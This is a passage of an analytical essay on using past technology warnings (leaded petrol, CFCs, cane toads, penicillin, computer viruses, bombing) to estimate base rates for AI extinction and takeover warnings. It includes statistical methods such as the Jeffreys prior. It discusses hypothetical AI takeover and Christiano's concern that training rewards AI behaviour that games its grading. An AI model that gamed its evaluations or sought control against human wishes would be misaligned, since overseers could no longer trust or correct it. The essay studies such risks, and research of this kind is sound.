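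Surveys give a broader picture of what colleagues think. In late 2023 Katja Grace and others at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%. Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and AI has advanced a lot since the survey.

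In a smaller 2025 survey, Severin Field studied why experts disagree. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to read them.

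Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the fear of extinction from AI. He argues that language models do not really understand the physical world, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into the goals of future systems. The three won computing's highest prize for related work, yet they disagree about whether that work could end in catastrophe.

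A median estimate of 5% is enough to support the 2023 statement, which asked only that people treat the risk of extinction as a global priority. It gives much less support to Christiano's warning of even odds within three years. The entry for colleagues should read "divided" for both warnings, with a note that Christiano's goes well beyond the typical view in the survey. Neither case resembles the collider warning, where physicists considered the danger negligible.

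The dispute over radioactive fallout in the 1950s is a better match on this feature. The chemist Linus Pauling wrote of a "real possibility" that each series of nuclear tests above a certain size killed 100,000 people. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, defended the tests. Mazur writes that supporters like Teller exaggerated the benefits and minimised the risks, while opponents did the opposite. Both men were eminent, but neither had made his name studying the effects of radiation on health. An alarm dataset with a single column for "expert" would record Pauling's warning as expert opinion and leave out the experts who defended the tests.

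### When the seller gives the warning

Unusually, the company heads who signed the 2023 statement were developing the technology it warned about. Tobacco companies, by contrast, paid scientists and public relations firms to cast doubt on the evidence against smoking. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some regulated companies recruited reputable scientists to defend their products if anyone linked those products to a hazard. They also cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who argues that risk assessors with a stake in a technology typically underestimate its dangers, partly because they tend to treat unidentified risks as zero.

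If sellers normally play down risks, a seller who admits to one deserves extra attention. Courts treat a statement against the speaker's own interest as more credible for much the same reason. On this reading, a company that says its product could kill everyone is being candid even though the warning invites regulation and lawsuits and may frighten away customers and staff.

Critics see these warnings as marketing. A technology powerful enough to end the world also sounds powerful enough to transform a business, which appeals to investors. Talk of extinction can draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. It can also justify rules that large companies can afford and smaller rivals can't. The 2023 statement carried little risk of later embarrassment for the people who signed it, since it gave no date or probability.

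Past cases offer some support for both readings. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against the dangers of alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse sold. Edison's warnings served his business, but they also described a real hazard, since high-voltage wires were killing people in New York. As is usual when companies raise alarms, though, he was warning about a competitor's product.

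The history of recombinant DNA is closer to the AI case. Stanford used a safety concern to defend a commercial plan. In November 1974, during the voluntary pause, it filed for a patent on the basic techniques, arguing that a patent would help control how people used the technology and so keep it safe. Yi finds little evidence that it did. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and researchers at his university broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

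But the commercial plan doesn't explain the original warning, which Pollack gave years before the patent. Mertz gave up her experiment, and other researchers later did the kind of cloning she had planned and secured the patents. Her sacrifice is good evidence that she was sincere, though it doesn't show that the danger was real.

For AI, the most useful evidence about motive is what a warner gave up. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later dropped the condition. Marketing is a poor explanation for these warnings, or for those of Bengio, a university professor. It is still plausibly part of the explanation when a chief executive warns of extinction and carries on as before. The question of motive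 also applies to people who reassure the public. LeCun dismissed the danger for years, and for most of that time he was a senior scientist at Meta, which was also developing AI.

Motive is a poor filter, however, because so few past warnings match. Suppose a researcher looks for people who warned of catastrophe from a technology they were developing, finds only recombinant DNA, and counts that warning as false. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated share of such warnings that are true is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 85%. Filtering on whether the warner works on the technology, and on whether colleagues are divided, should leave more cases. The warner's interests can then go in a separate column, so that anyone who suspects marketing can remove the cases where the warner stood to gain and see whether the rate changes.

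## Matching on new and irreversible harm

The 2023 extinction statement and Christiano's warning both describe something that has never happened. Sceptics see this as a reason for doubt, while people who are worried reply that the lack of past cases is weak evidence when the danger is new. But "new" can refer to the technology, the mechanism of harm, or the scale of harm, and a danger can be new in one of these ways but not the others.

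### Three senses of novelty

Leaded petrol was new in the 1920s, but doctors had known for centuries that lead damages the nerves and the brain. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 the additive fatally poisoned five workers at a refinery in New Jersey, and public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would expose everyone else to lead. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the harm.

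Nobody disputed that lead was poisonous. Manufacturers of leaded petrol argued that people would breathe in too little lead from exhaust to matter, and in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. Later research showed that small doses do harm, especially to children's brains. The United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

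CFCs were already a familiar product when chemists warned of a new danger from them. Midgley's team developed these chlorine compounds in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. In 1930 Midgley showed that the gas was neither by inhaling some in front of an audience and blowing out a candle with it. In 1974, after CFCs had been in use for more than forty years, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of a danger nobody had thought to test for. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from that light. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

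In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. This confirmed Molina and Rowland's warning, although they had expected a gradual thinning around the world. The damage is worst over Antarctica because a ring of polar winds holds very cold air in place, and chlorine from CFCs interacts with cloud particles that form in that air (NOAA 2026). Molina and Rowland were right about the chemical and the harm but missed part of the mechanism. Their warning should still count as true, because it said that CFCs would deplete ozone. A stricter rule would exclude many good warnings about new mechanisms, since the first people to describe a mechanism rarely get all the details right.

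The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was new in all three senses. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested to colleagues that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, spreading the reaction around the planet. The physicist Emil Konopinski showed that this could not happen. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi still took joking bets on the end of the world in the hours before the first test in July 1945.

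Fusion can spread through the air only if it adds energy faster than the hot air loses it. Fast-moving electrons radiate energy away, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. In a 1946 report, Konopinski and two colleagues deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses much more readily than they had reason to believe. They still found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

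Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that the report left open a "distant probability" of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way and recommended further work. Kent still considers the fear fairly definitively refuted. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

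People who retell the story often say that the physicists put the risk at three in a million. The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, in 1959. She reported that Compton would have stopped the work if the risk had been any higher. Kent notes that Compton could easily have disowned the remark if Buck had misunderstood him. But the 1946 report compares energy gains with energy losses and gives no such probability, so the entry for probability should read "not stated".

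The wartime fear was not strictly a warning, because the physicists raised it and settled it in secret. An alarm dataset limited to public claims would leave it out. That limit is sensible, but it makes insiders look more reliable than they are, because the false alarms they check and dismiss in private never enter the record.

| Warning | New technology | New mechanism | Harm on an unseen scale | Verdict |
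|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1920s | Yes | No | No | True |
| CFCs and ozone, 1974 | No | Yes | Partly | True |
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 (private) | Yes | Yes | Yes | False |
| AI attacks on critical systems, 2025 | Yes | No | Not stated | Open |
| AI takeover, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |

Of the three senses, a new mechanism probably matters most to whether a warning comes true. The people who warned about leaded petrol had to be right only about the dose, while Molina and Rowland also had to be right about a chain of reactions that nobody had observed in the stratosphere. A warning can fail at each extra step, so warnings about new mechanisms should come true less often. Three cases are too few to confirm this. Both warnings about new mechanisms looked speculative at first, but they differed in their physics and chemistry, which other scientists could check.

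Konopinski could check on paper whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because physicists already understood how nuclei repel each other and how hot electrons radiate. Nobody has comparable equations for losing control of an AI system. The novelty of the mechanism is therefore a reason to be less sure either that an AI takeover will happen or that it won't. Novelty matters less for the British cyber warning, because attackers have exploited unfixed flaws for decades and the open question is how much AI will help them.

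### How permanent the harm would be

People often call any long-lasting harm "irreversible", including damage to the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, scientists estimated in 2022 that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, nearly eighty years after the treaty.

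The ozone layer is recovering unevenly. NOAA reported in November 2026 that the year's hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, mostly because of unusual weather. It would have been larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their peak level of 2000. Space debris and emissions of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). A filter for "irreversible" harm should probably drop the ozone warning, while a filter for "harm that lasts more than a generation" should keep it.

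Some losses are permanent but local. In 1977 officials on the Pacific island of Moorea released a predatory snail to control another snail that was eating crops. Within about ten years the predator had wiped out the island's native tree snails in the wild. Zoos saved several species, but others are extinct. The same thing has happened on many islands without any plan. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes how people brought pigs, dogs and rats to islands whose animals had never evolved defences against them.

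The form should also say who suffers the permanent loss. When a country removes lead from its petrol, the amount in people's blood falls within years, but adults whose brains were damaged by lead in childhood do not recover. If any irreversible injury to one person counted, the filter would exclude almost none of the health warnings in Mazur's list.

| Grade | Example | Who could record it afterwards |
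|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | Ozone layer | Everyone |
| Permanent local loss | Moorea's tree snails | Everyone |
| Permanent worldwide loss with survivors | End of human self-determination | Survivors |
| Human extinction | Ignition of the atmosphere | Nobody |

Christiano's warning belongs in the third grade, because it warns of many deaths but could come true without everyone dying. The 2023 statement belongs in the fourth. Past warnings are scarce in both grades, but no one could ever find a true one in the fourth, because no one would have survived.

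### Why a filter for extinction leaves no true warnings

Suppose someone keeps only past warnings of human extinction. The collider warning remains, along with atmospheric ignition if private fears count. Every resolved warning in this subset, including these two, was false. The share that came true would be 0% however dangerous the technologies had been, because nobody would be left to count a warning that came true.

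This is an example of *observation selection*, in which the evidence people can gather depends on their being there to gather it. Imagine ten inventions, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would survive all ten about 35% of the time. If each invention had only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive about 99% of the time. In either case, any survivors would look back on ten inventions and no extinctions.

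People who have lived through many dangerous inventions have some reason to think that such inventions are less deadly than they feared. The philosopher John Leslie used a story about a firing squad to argue against dismissing this kind of evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. The argument is strongest for inventions that appeared within someone's own lifetime, because that person was already alive and could have died. It is more controversial for risks that humanity ran before anyone now living was born.

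The dispute matters more as the record gets longer. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every invention carries the same risk, which is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The table shows their estimate of the risk from the next invention if they treat survival as ordinary evidence and if they ignore it.

| Inventions survived | Survival counts fully | Survival counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|
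| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.15% | 5% |

Therefore, observation selection can at most remove the reassurance that a clean record would otherwise give, leaving people with what they believed about the risk before they looked. A pessimist who cites it has answered the argument "we have always survived" but still needs a separate reason to think the risk is high.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found one way to reduce survivorship bias in estimates of the risk from natural disasters such as cosmic explosions. If such events often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the disasters had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that these disasters hit a planet less than about once in a billion years. This method doesn't work for modern inventions because they are all recent.

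Smaller disasters are more useful evidence because they leave survivors to record them. If new technologies often had the power to kill everyone, some would probably have killed a few per cent of humanity by now. Steinhardt finds that no technology has directly caused a catastrophe that killed even 1% of humanity within ten years. This is better evidence of safety than the absence of extinction. But it is weak evidence about any technology that would either do little harm or kill everyone, and some people expect superintelligent AI to be like that.

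### Estimating a rate from no true cases

A rate of 0% from a handful of cases is too confident, so anyone who reports an extinction subset needs a way to turn "none out of n" into an estimate. The Jeffreys prior provides one. A prior of the form Beta(a, b) acts like a set of imaginary earlier cases, a of them true and b of them false. After someone observes k true cases out of n, the average estimate becomes

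(a + k)/(a + b + n)

The Jeffreys prior sets a and b to 0.5 each, which amounts to adding one imaginary case that is half true and half false. With no true cases, k is zero, and the estimate is

0.5/(n + 1) = 1/(2n + 2)

An upper bound comes from a different argument. If each case has the same independent chance r of coming true, all n cases turn out false with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this probability to 1% and solving for r gives

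r = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this 99% upper bound, a clean record would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring. The bound doesn't depend on a prior, but it assumes that survival is ordinary evidence, so anyone who takes observation selection seriously should trust it less.

A subset as small as the ignition and collider cases can establish little. With n = 2, the Jeffreys estimate is 1/6, or about 17%, and the upper bound is 90%. Every past warning of extinction may have been false, but if that claim rests on two cases, it hardly limits how high the risk could be.

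Freitas-Groff applied both formulas to threatening inventions, using a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions. An invention counted as threatening if Freitas-Groff could construct a story in which it caused something close to extinction. One method counted single inventions, and another grouped them into distinct categories. A third used the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly say could cause extinction to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed equally threatening.

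The table gives the results for the fifty years after an invention. The numbers of cases come from working backwards through the formula, and the third is not a whole number because it comes from a share. The last two columns repeat the calculation with other priors. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The sceptical prior, Beta(0.01, 0.99), adds one imaginary case with a 1% chance of being true.

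| What counts as a case | n | Jeffreys estimate | 99% upper bound | Uniform prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40.1% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| Inventions, estimated from today's share | 6.9 | 6.3% | 48.7% | 11.2% | 0.13% |

The tenfold spread in the Jeffreys column comes entirely from how technologies are counted. Someone who lists the fission bomb and the hydrogen bomb separately gets a lower risk estimate for AI than someone who lists "nuclear weapons" once. Optimists and pessimists can therefore split or merge categories to get an estimate that favors their view.

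The choice of prior matters even more. Moving from the uniform to the sceptical prior divides the estimate by about ninety or a hundred in every row. With no true cases, the data can lower the estimate but can't determine where it should start. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the estimates depend heavily on the prior, and suggests treating the Jeffreys figures as a rough upper limit, partly because they ignore the hundreds of thousands of years humans have already survived.

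The ten-year figures show the same weakness. For categories of invention, Freitas-Groff estimates a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years and 5.0% within fifty. If the yearly risk were constant, a 5.0% chance over fifty years would mean about 1% over ten. The two estimates are close because the formula doesn't include time. The length of the period affects only how many cases qualify. The 4.5% figure corresponds to ten categories and the 5.0% figure to nine, presumably because one more category had existed for ten years but not for fifty.

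The calculation still shows that a history without extinctions is compatible with a risk of several per cent, so nobody can dismiss the AI warning just because humanity has survived every earlier invention. It also shows that the same history does not support a figure like Christiano's 50%, which has to rest on arguments about AI itself or on a different comparison, such as Freitas-Groff's with the arrival of a new species.

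### Raising the threshold for harm

Many events have killed large numbers of people without ending humanity, so their rate can be estimated from past cases, while the rate of human extinction cannot. Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population of the time. Eleven events since 1500, all of them wars, famines or epidemics, killed at least 1% of humanity in under ten years, so the chance of one starting in a given year was about 2%. Raising the threshold to 10% of humanity lowers that chance to about 0.2%.

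The second figure comes from a fitted curve, not a count. The larger events roughly followed a pattern in which raising the death threshold tenfold lowers the rate tenfold. The pattern does not match the record for smaller disasters. It predicts a rate of about 20% a year for events killing 0.1% of humanity, but the recorded rate is 8%, perhaps because historians missed many of them. Records also improve over time, which may explain why catastrophes seem unusually common between 1850 and 1950.

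These are rates of events, not warnings, but they show why past warnings should also be matched on the severity of the harm. A warning could count towards Mazur's 58% even if the threat harmed only a few thousand people. Applying the same percentage to a warning of extinction would ignore how much rarer large disasters are than small ones. The drop from 2% to 0.2% isn't an exact correction, because people don't issue warnings at random, but anyone applying a base rate from milder harms to a severe one should lower it first.

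Extending the curve to the death of all humanity would give a risk of 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years. That falls inside Freitas-Groff's range, but the agreement is little evidence for the estimate. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and a risk of 0.02% a year would imply about sixty expected extinctions in that time. Anyone who gives survival even slight weight as evidence should conclude that the risk of extinction has been much lower than the curve implies.

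New technology could raise the rate again. Steinhardt puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity within 25 years at about 5% based on the historical rate alone, and expects AI to add another 10 percentage points. No technology in the data caused such a catastrophe, so the added risk rests on Steinhardt's judgement that AI, which can copy itself and might learn to coordinate, resembles the epidemics and organised groups of people that did.

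## Matching on agency or misuse

If everyone had stopped selling leaded petrol in 1930, the amount of lead in the air would have started to fall. A harm that can spread or adapt by itself may continue after people stop causing it. Christiano's warning is about a technology of that sort, while the British cyber warning is about criminals and spies with better tools. Two questions separate such warnings:

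1. Does somebody have to want the harm?
2. Could the harm keep growing after people stopped using the technology?

A warning is about misuse if the answer to the first question is yes, and about agency if the answer to the second is yes. Some warnings are about both. Most warnings in alarm datasets are about neither, because they concern side effects. Mazur's list includes X-ray machines in shoe shops, mercury in fish and fluoride in drinking water. Nobody wanted these to hurt people, and none of them could multiply. Chemical mace, a spray made for use against people, is a partial exception. Green and Armstrong's search for environmental alarms was also unlikely to find many warnings about weapons or runaway machines.

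A filter for agency or misuse would therefore leave very little of Mazur's list, and the 58% rate is mostly a rate for side effects. Anyone who wants closer matches has to collect them by hand, which favors cases where harm occurred. People still tell the story of an imported animal that became a plague, but they have probably forgotten any warning about an imported insect that then did no harm.

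### Things that spread or adapt by themselves

In the 1930s Australian sugar growers were losing crops to native beetles, whose larvae ate the cane's roots. Staff at the industry's research bureau learned that growers in Puerto Rico were using a large American toad against such beetles, and in August 1935 they released 2,400 toads in Queensland. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the staff had not studied the effect on other wildlife or even established that the toads would eat the beetles. The State Library of Queensland quotes an argument for introducing the toad: there was "no evidence to show that its presence here would prove harmful".

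Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, pointed out that the cane toad had no enemies, ate almost anything and bred all year round. He wrote in 1936 that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". By then he had persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. According to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, the ban lasted from December 1935 to September 1936, when the prime minister gave in to lobbying by the sugar industry and the Queensland government. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* reports that eminent scientists called Froggatt "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of "an incurable bias". They had some grounds for confidence, since an imported moth had recently brought Australia's prickly pear cactus under control.

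The toads had no appreciable effect on the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned the animals that tried to eat them. Freshwater crocodiles declined by 65% to 77% in some rivers, according to *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) found that one species of giant monitor lizard collapsed while another was largely unaffected. Froggatt's warning should count as true, although scientists at the time did not understand that poisoning would be the main problem. The first survey of the harm to wildlife came out in 1975, so an early verdict could easily have been wrong, as with asbestos.

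The toads also changed as they spread. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, combined 44 radio-tracking studies covering 650 animals. Toads in South America and Hawaii move little, but the average distance travelled by those crossing tropical Australia rose from about 20 metres a day to 200. Only the most mobile toads reach the front of the invasion, where they breed with one another, and their offspring inherit the tendency to travel. The north-western front sped up from less than 15 kilometres a year to more than 50, while the front in the cooler south has stayed below 10.

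This is a good precedent for a release that people could not undo and for experts who took a lack of evidence as reassurance. It is a poor precedent for a takeover, because toads don't plan or learn from attempts to stop them, and they needed decades to cross a continent. In one respect, though, toads are harder to stop, because they need nothing from people, while AI systems depend on chips and electricity that people can cut off, at least for now.

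When Alexander Fleming accepted a Nobel Prize for discovering penicillin, he warned about its misuse. In *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) imagined a Mr X who treats his sore throat with too little of the drug. The surviving bacteria become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works. Fleming knew that researchers could easily produce resistant microbes in the laboratory and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. In *The Silent Pandemic*, Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini (2026) describe earlier evidence of drug resistance. In 1940, before doctors could prescribe penicillin, biochemists identified a bacterial enzyme that destroys it. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich had seen parasites become resistant to arsenic compounds before the First World War.

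The warning came true quickly. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcal strains resistant to penicillin rose from 12.5% in April 1946 to 38% in June 1947 and 59% in 1948. Bacterial resistance to drugs of all kinds directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and researchers forecast that it could cause 1.91 million a year by 2050, according to *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*.

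Fleming was right about the danger but mostly wrong about how it would arise. Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, say that the story of Mr X fits only a narrow set of situations, which excludes the streptococcal sore throat in the example. Most resistance that comes from treating people develops in other bacteria that live in the patient's body and happen to be exposed to the drug. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough", but longer courses and drugs that kill a wider range of bacteria expose more of these bystanders, so the advice can make resistance worse. Someone can likewise accept a warning about AI and still doubt the remedy that comes with it.

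A strict coder might leave Fleming's warning out of the agency group, because it is the bacteria that adapt, not the penicillin, and they do so without anticipating the next drug. The case matches one part of Christiano's argument better than it matches the takeover itself. Antibiotics leave behind whichever bacteria can survive them, and Christiano fears that training similarly favours whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that games the grading.

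The third case, from engineering, is Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary matter. Drexler warned that if such machines got loose, they might multiply faster than any living thing and consume the natural world, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". Forty years later, nobody has built such a machine. Freitas-Groff cites an estimate that nanotechnology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending civilisation for good or killing everyone.

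Drexler's warning is hard to score because he gave no date and made it conditional on somebody building self-replicating machines. It counts as false if undated warnings get 10 or 30 years to come true, and stays open until 2036 if they get 50. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators and that deliberate abuse was the more serious worry, which turned an agency warning into a misuse warning. The main difference from AI is that manufacturers had little commercial reason to build a machine that copies itself in the wild, whereas AI companies compete to sell agents that can work for long periods without supervision.

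The recombinant DNA warning belongs beside these three, since people feared that engineered bacteria would spread, and it was false.

### Bombers and computer viruses

Stanley Baldwin's 1932 forecast that bombing would wipe out European civilisation is a clear misuse warning, because he told Parliament that the men who flew would decide how to use the power they now had. Baldwin's forecast was unconditional, but Palladium also quotes Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, who said in the same debate that civilisation would be wiped out unless air warfare was restrained.

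Baldwin correctly foresaw that air forces would bomb cities, but greatly overestimated how destructive the bombing would be. Palladium estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Palladium's essay attacks predictions of doom and its figures are rough, but Baldwin's forecast would still be wrong even if the true figures were much higher.

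Somebody usually does want to do harm, so the doubt about a misuse warning is mostly about how much they can do and what holds them back. Many people in the 1930s expected air forces to drop poison gas on cities. In Europe none did, partly because each side feared retaliation. Misuse warnings may often fail this way. Fear of retaliation would not restrain an AI system that had nothing to fear from people, and it might not restrain a terrorist with an engineered virus. The bombers Stanley Baldwin warned about also needed factories, airfields and thousands of trained crew, while people who warn about the misuse of AI often worry about small groups.

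Computer viruses belong to both groups. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student, thought of an experimental virus in November 1983 for a weekly seminar on computer security (Cohen 1984, *Experiments with Computer Viruses*). He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He tested the idea on working systems with the administrators' permission. He avoided exploiting programming mistakes because he wanted to show that the weakness lay in the security policies.

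*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) also proved that no program can detect every virus without making mistakes. If a perfect detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus". Either verdict would be wrong, because the program would spread if cleared and would infect nothing if flagged as a virus. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), pointed to the potential for "widespread damage" and argued that defence was infeasible in large classes of systems.

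In November 1988 a self-copying program slowed down much of the early internet. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that it had infected up to 6,000 of the network's more than 60,000 computers within hours. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage, though the auditors thought a few changes to the code could have made it far more destructive. A later virus reached about 500,000 users within days. Cohen was right to warn of widespread damage, but computers remained usable despite his proof, because a detector that makes some mistakes is still useful.

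The programmer who released the 1988 program lost control of it and asked a friend to send out an anonymous apology with instructions for removing it. A person started the harm, as in any misuse case, but the program then spread without direction and against its author's wishes. An alarm dataset should therefore have separate yes-or-no columns for agency and misuse, so that a case can count as both. AI may produce many such mixed cases, for example if a criminal gives an AI agent a target and lets it work out the method. The 1988 program could not invent a new method when defenders found a way to block it.

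| Warning | Spreads unaided | Adapts unaided | Makes plans | Someone wants the harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing, 1932 | No | No | No | Yes | False |
| Cane toads, 1936 | Yes | Yes | No | No | True |
| Penicillin resistance, 1945 | Yes | Yes | No | No | True |
| Computer viruses, 1984 | Yes | Rarely | No | Usually | True |
| Grey goo, 1986 | Yes | Not stated | No | No | False or open |
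| AI attacks on critical systems, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Open |
| AI takeover, 2026 | Implied | Implied | Yes | No | Open |

People who fear an AI takeover worry most about AI's ability to make plans. None of the past technologies in the table had this ability, and matching on "agency" in the broad sense of spreading or adapting doesn't capture it.

### Comparing AI with agents instead of warnings

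One way to fill the gap is to study what happened when more capable agents arrived, instead of studying warnings. Freitas-Groff argues that killing every human is hard to do by accident and easier for something that pursues goals, so comparing AI with asteroids and other accidental threats may be too reassuring. The comparison class of newly capable species consists of humans, other apes and primates, and mammals that people have introduced to new places. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of other species that died out as a result range from 0% to 67%.

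The top of the range comes from the megafauna, large animals such as mammoths that disappeared after humans reached their part of the world. About half of the megafauna species were lost, and 67% of the genera (groups of related species). The lower estimates vary mainly with which species count as newly capable. Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape or primate that had caused extinctions, so including them means dividing the human figure by the number of species or genera in the group.

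| What died out | Humans only | Average over great apes | Average over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Mammal species, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Introduced mammals also had a small effect on bird extinctions. Each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of dying out by about 0.6 percentage points, and new plant-eaters did not raise it.

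Averaging over apes is hard to defend if the worry is about a species that can do what humans do, but it makes more sense if the claim is that greater intelligence is dangerous in general. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. So greater intelligence does not always give one species control over another, and people who use the human example need to explain why AI would resemble humans and not chimpanzees.

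The human figures also depend on how one measures time. The megafauna died out over tens of thousands of years. If AI took as long as a biological species to cause extinctions, the extinction share in its first fifty years would be close to zero. Freitas-Groff gives this assumption half the weight. He gives the other half to measuring time by the amount of computation, in which case AI could go through the equivalent of early human history within fifty years. The human figures for the first fifty years are therefore about half of those in the table.

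Humans killed off other species by hunting them, spreading disease and taking their land, and AI might do none of these. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all examples of one species expanding without regard for its neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. That is reasonable, but it assumes that AI would expand in this way, which is a large part of what people disagree about. The true risk could also be lower because humans design AI, whereas the species they killed off had no part in designing humans, or higher if AI becomes far more intelligent than any human.

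A share of species also doesn't translate directly into a probability for each one. If half of all large animals died out, a particular species may have had a higher or lower chance than 50%. Large animals that bred slowly were especially vulnerable. Humans also breed slowly, but there are more than eight billion of us and we live on every continent.

For Christiano's warning, control is a better measure than extinction. Freitas-Groff's starting estimates for the share of human resources that AI would come to control range from 5% to 60%, well above the estimates for extinction. These estimates are based partly on governments and companies, which are in some ways more capable than any individual and control up to half of the resources, depending on the measure. But people run governments and companies and own a good part of what these organizations control, so the figures are weak evidence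 about a takeover against human wishes.

### Earlier warnings about AI

Past warnings about AI are the closest match to current ones in technology, and often in the people who gave them. Few have yet proved right or wrong. For three of the better-known ones, the score depends heavily on how strictly one reads the warning.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user typed in. The company held back the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released that version in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had warned of fake news and spam, but critics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm about the end of the world. The warning was false for GPT-2 itself but true for language models in general, because OpenAI has since banned people for using its later models in covert political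 campaigns.

The second warning, made by many officials and commentators, was that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images made with AI) would mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections. That January, a robocall used a deepfake of Joe Biden's voice to urge Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Yet there is no good evidence that deepfakes changed the result of any national election. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 political deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in about half. The warning was right that people would make deepfakes to mislead voters, but if it meant that these would decide elections, it was apparently wrong.

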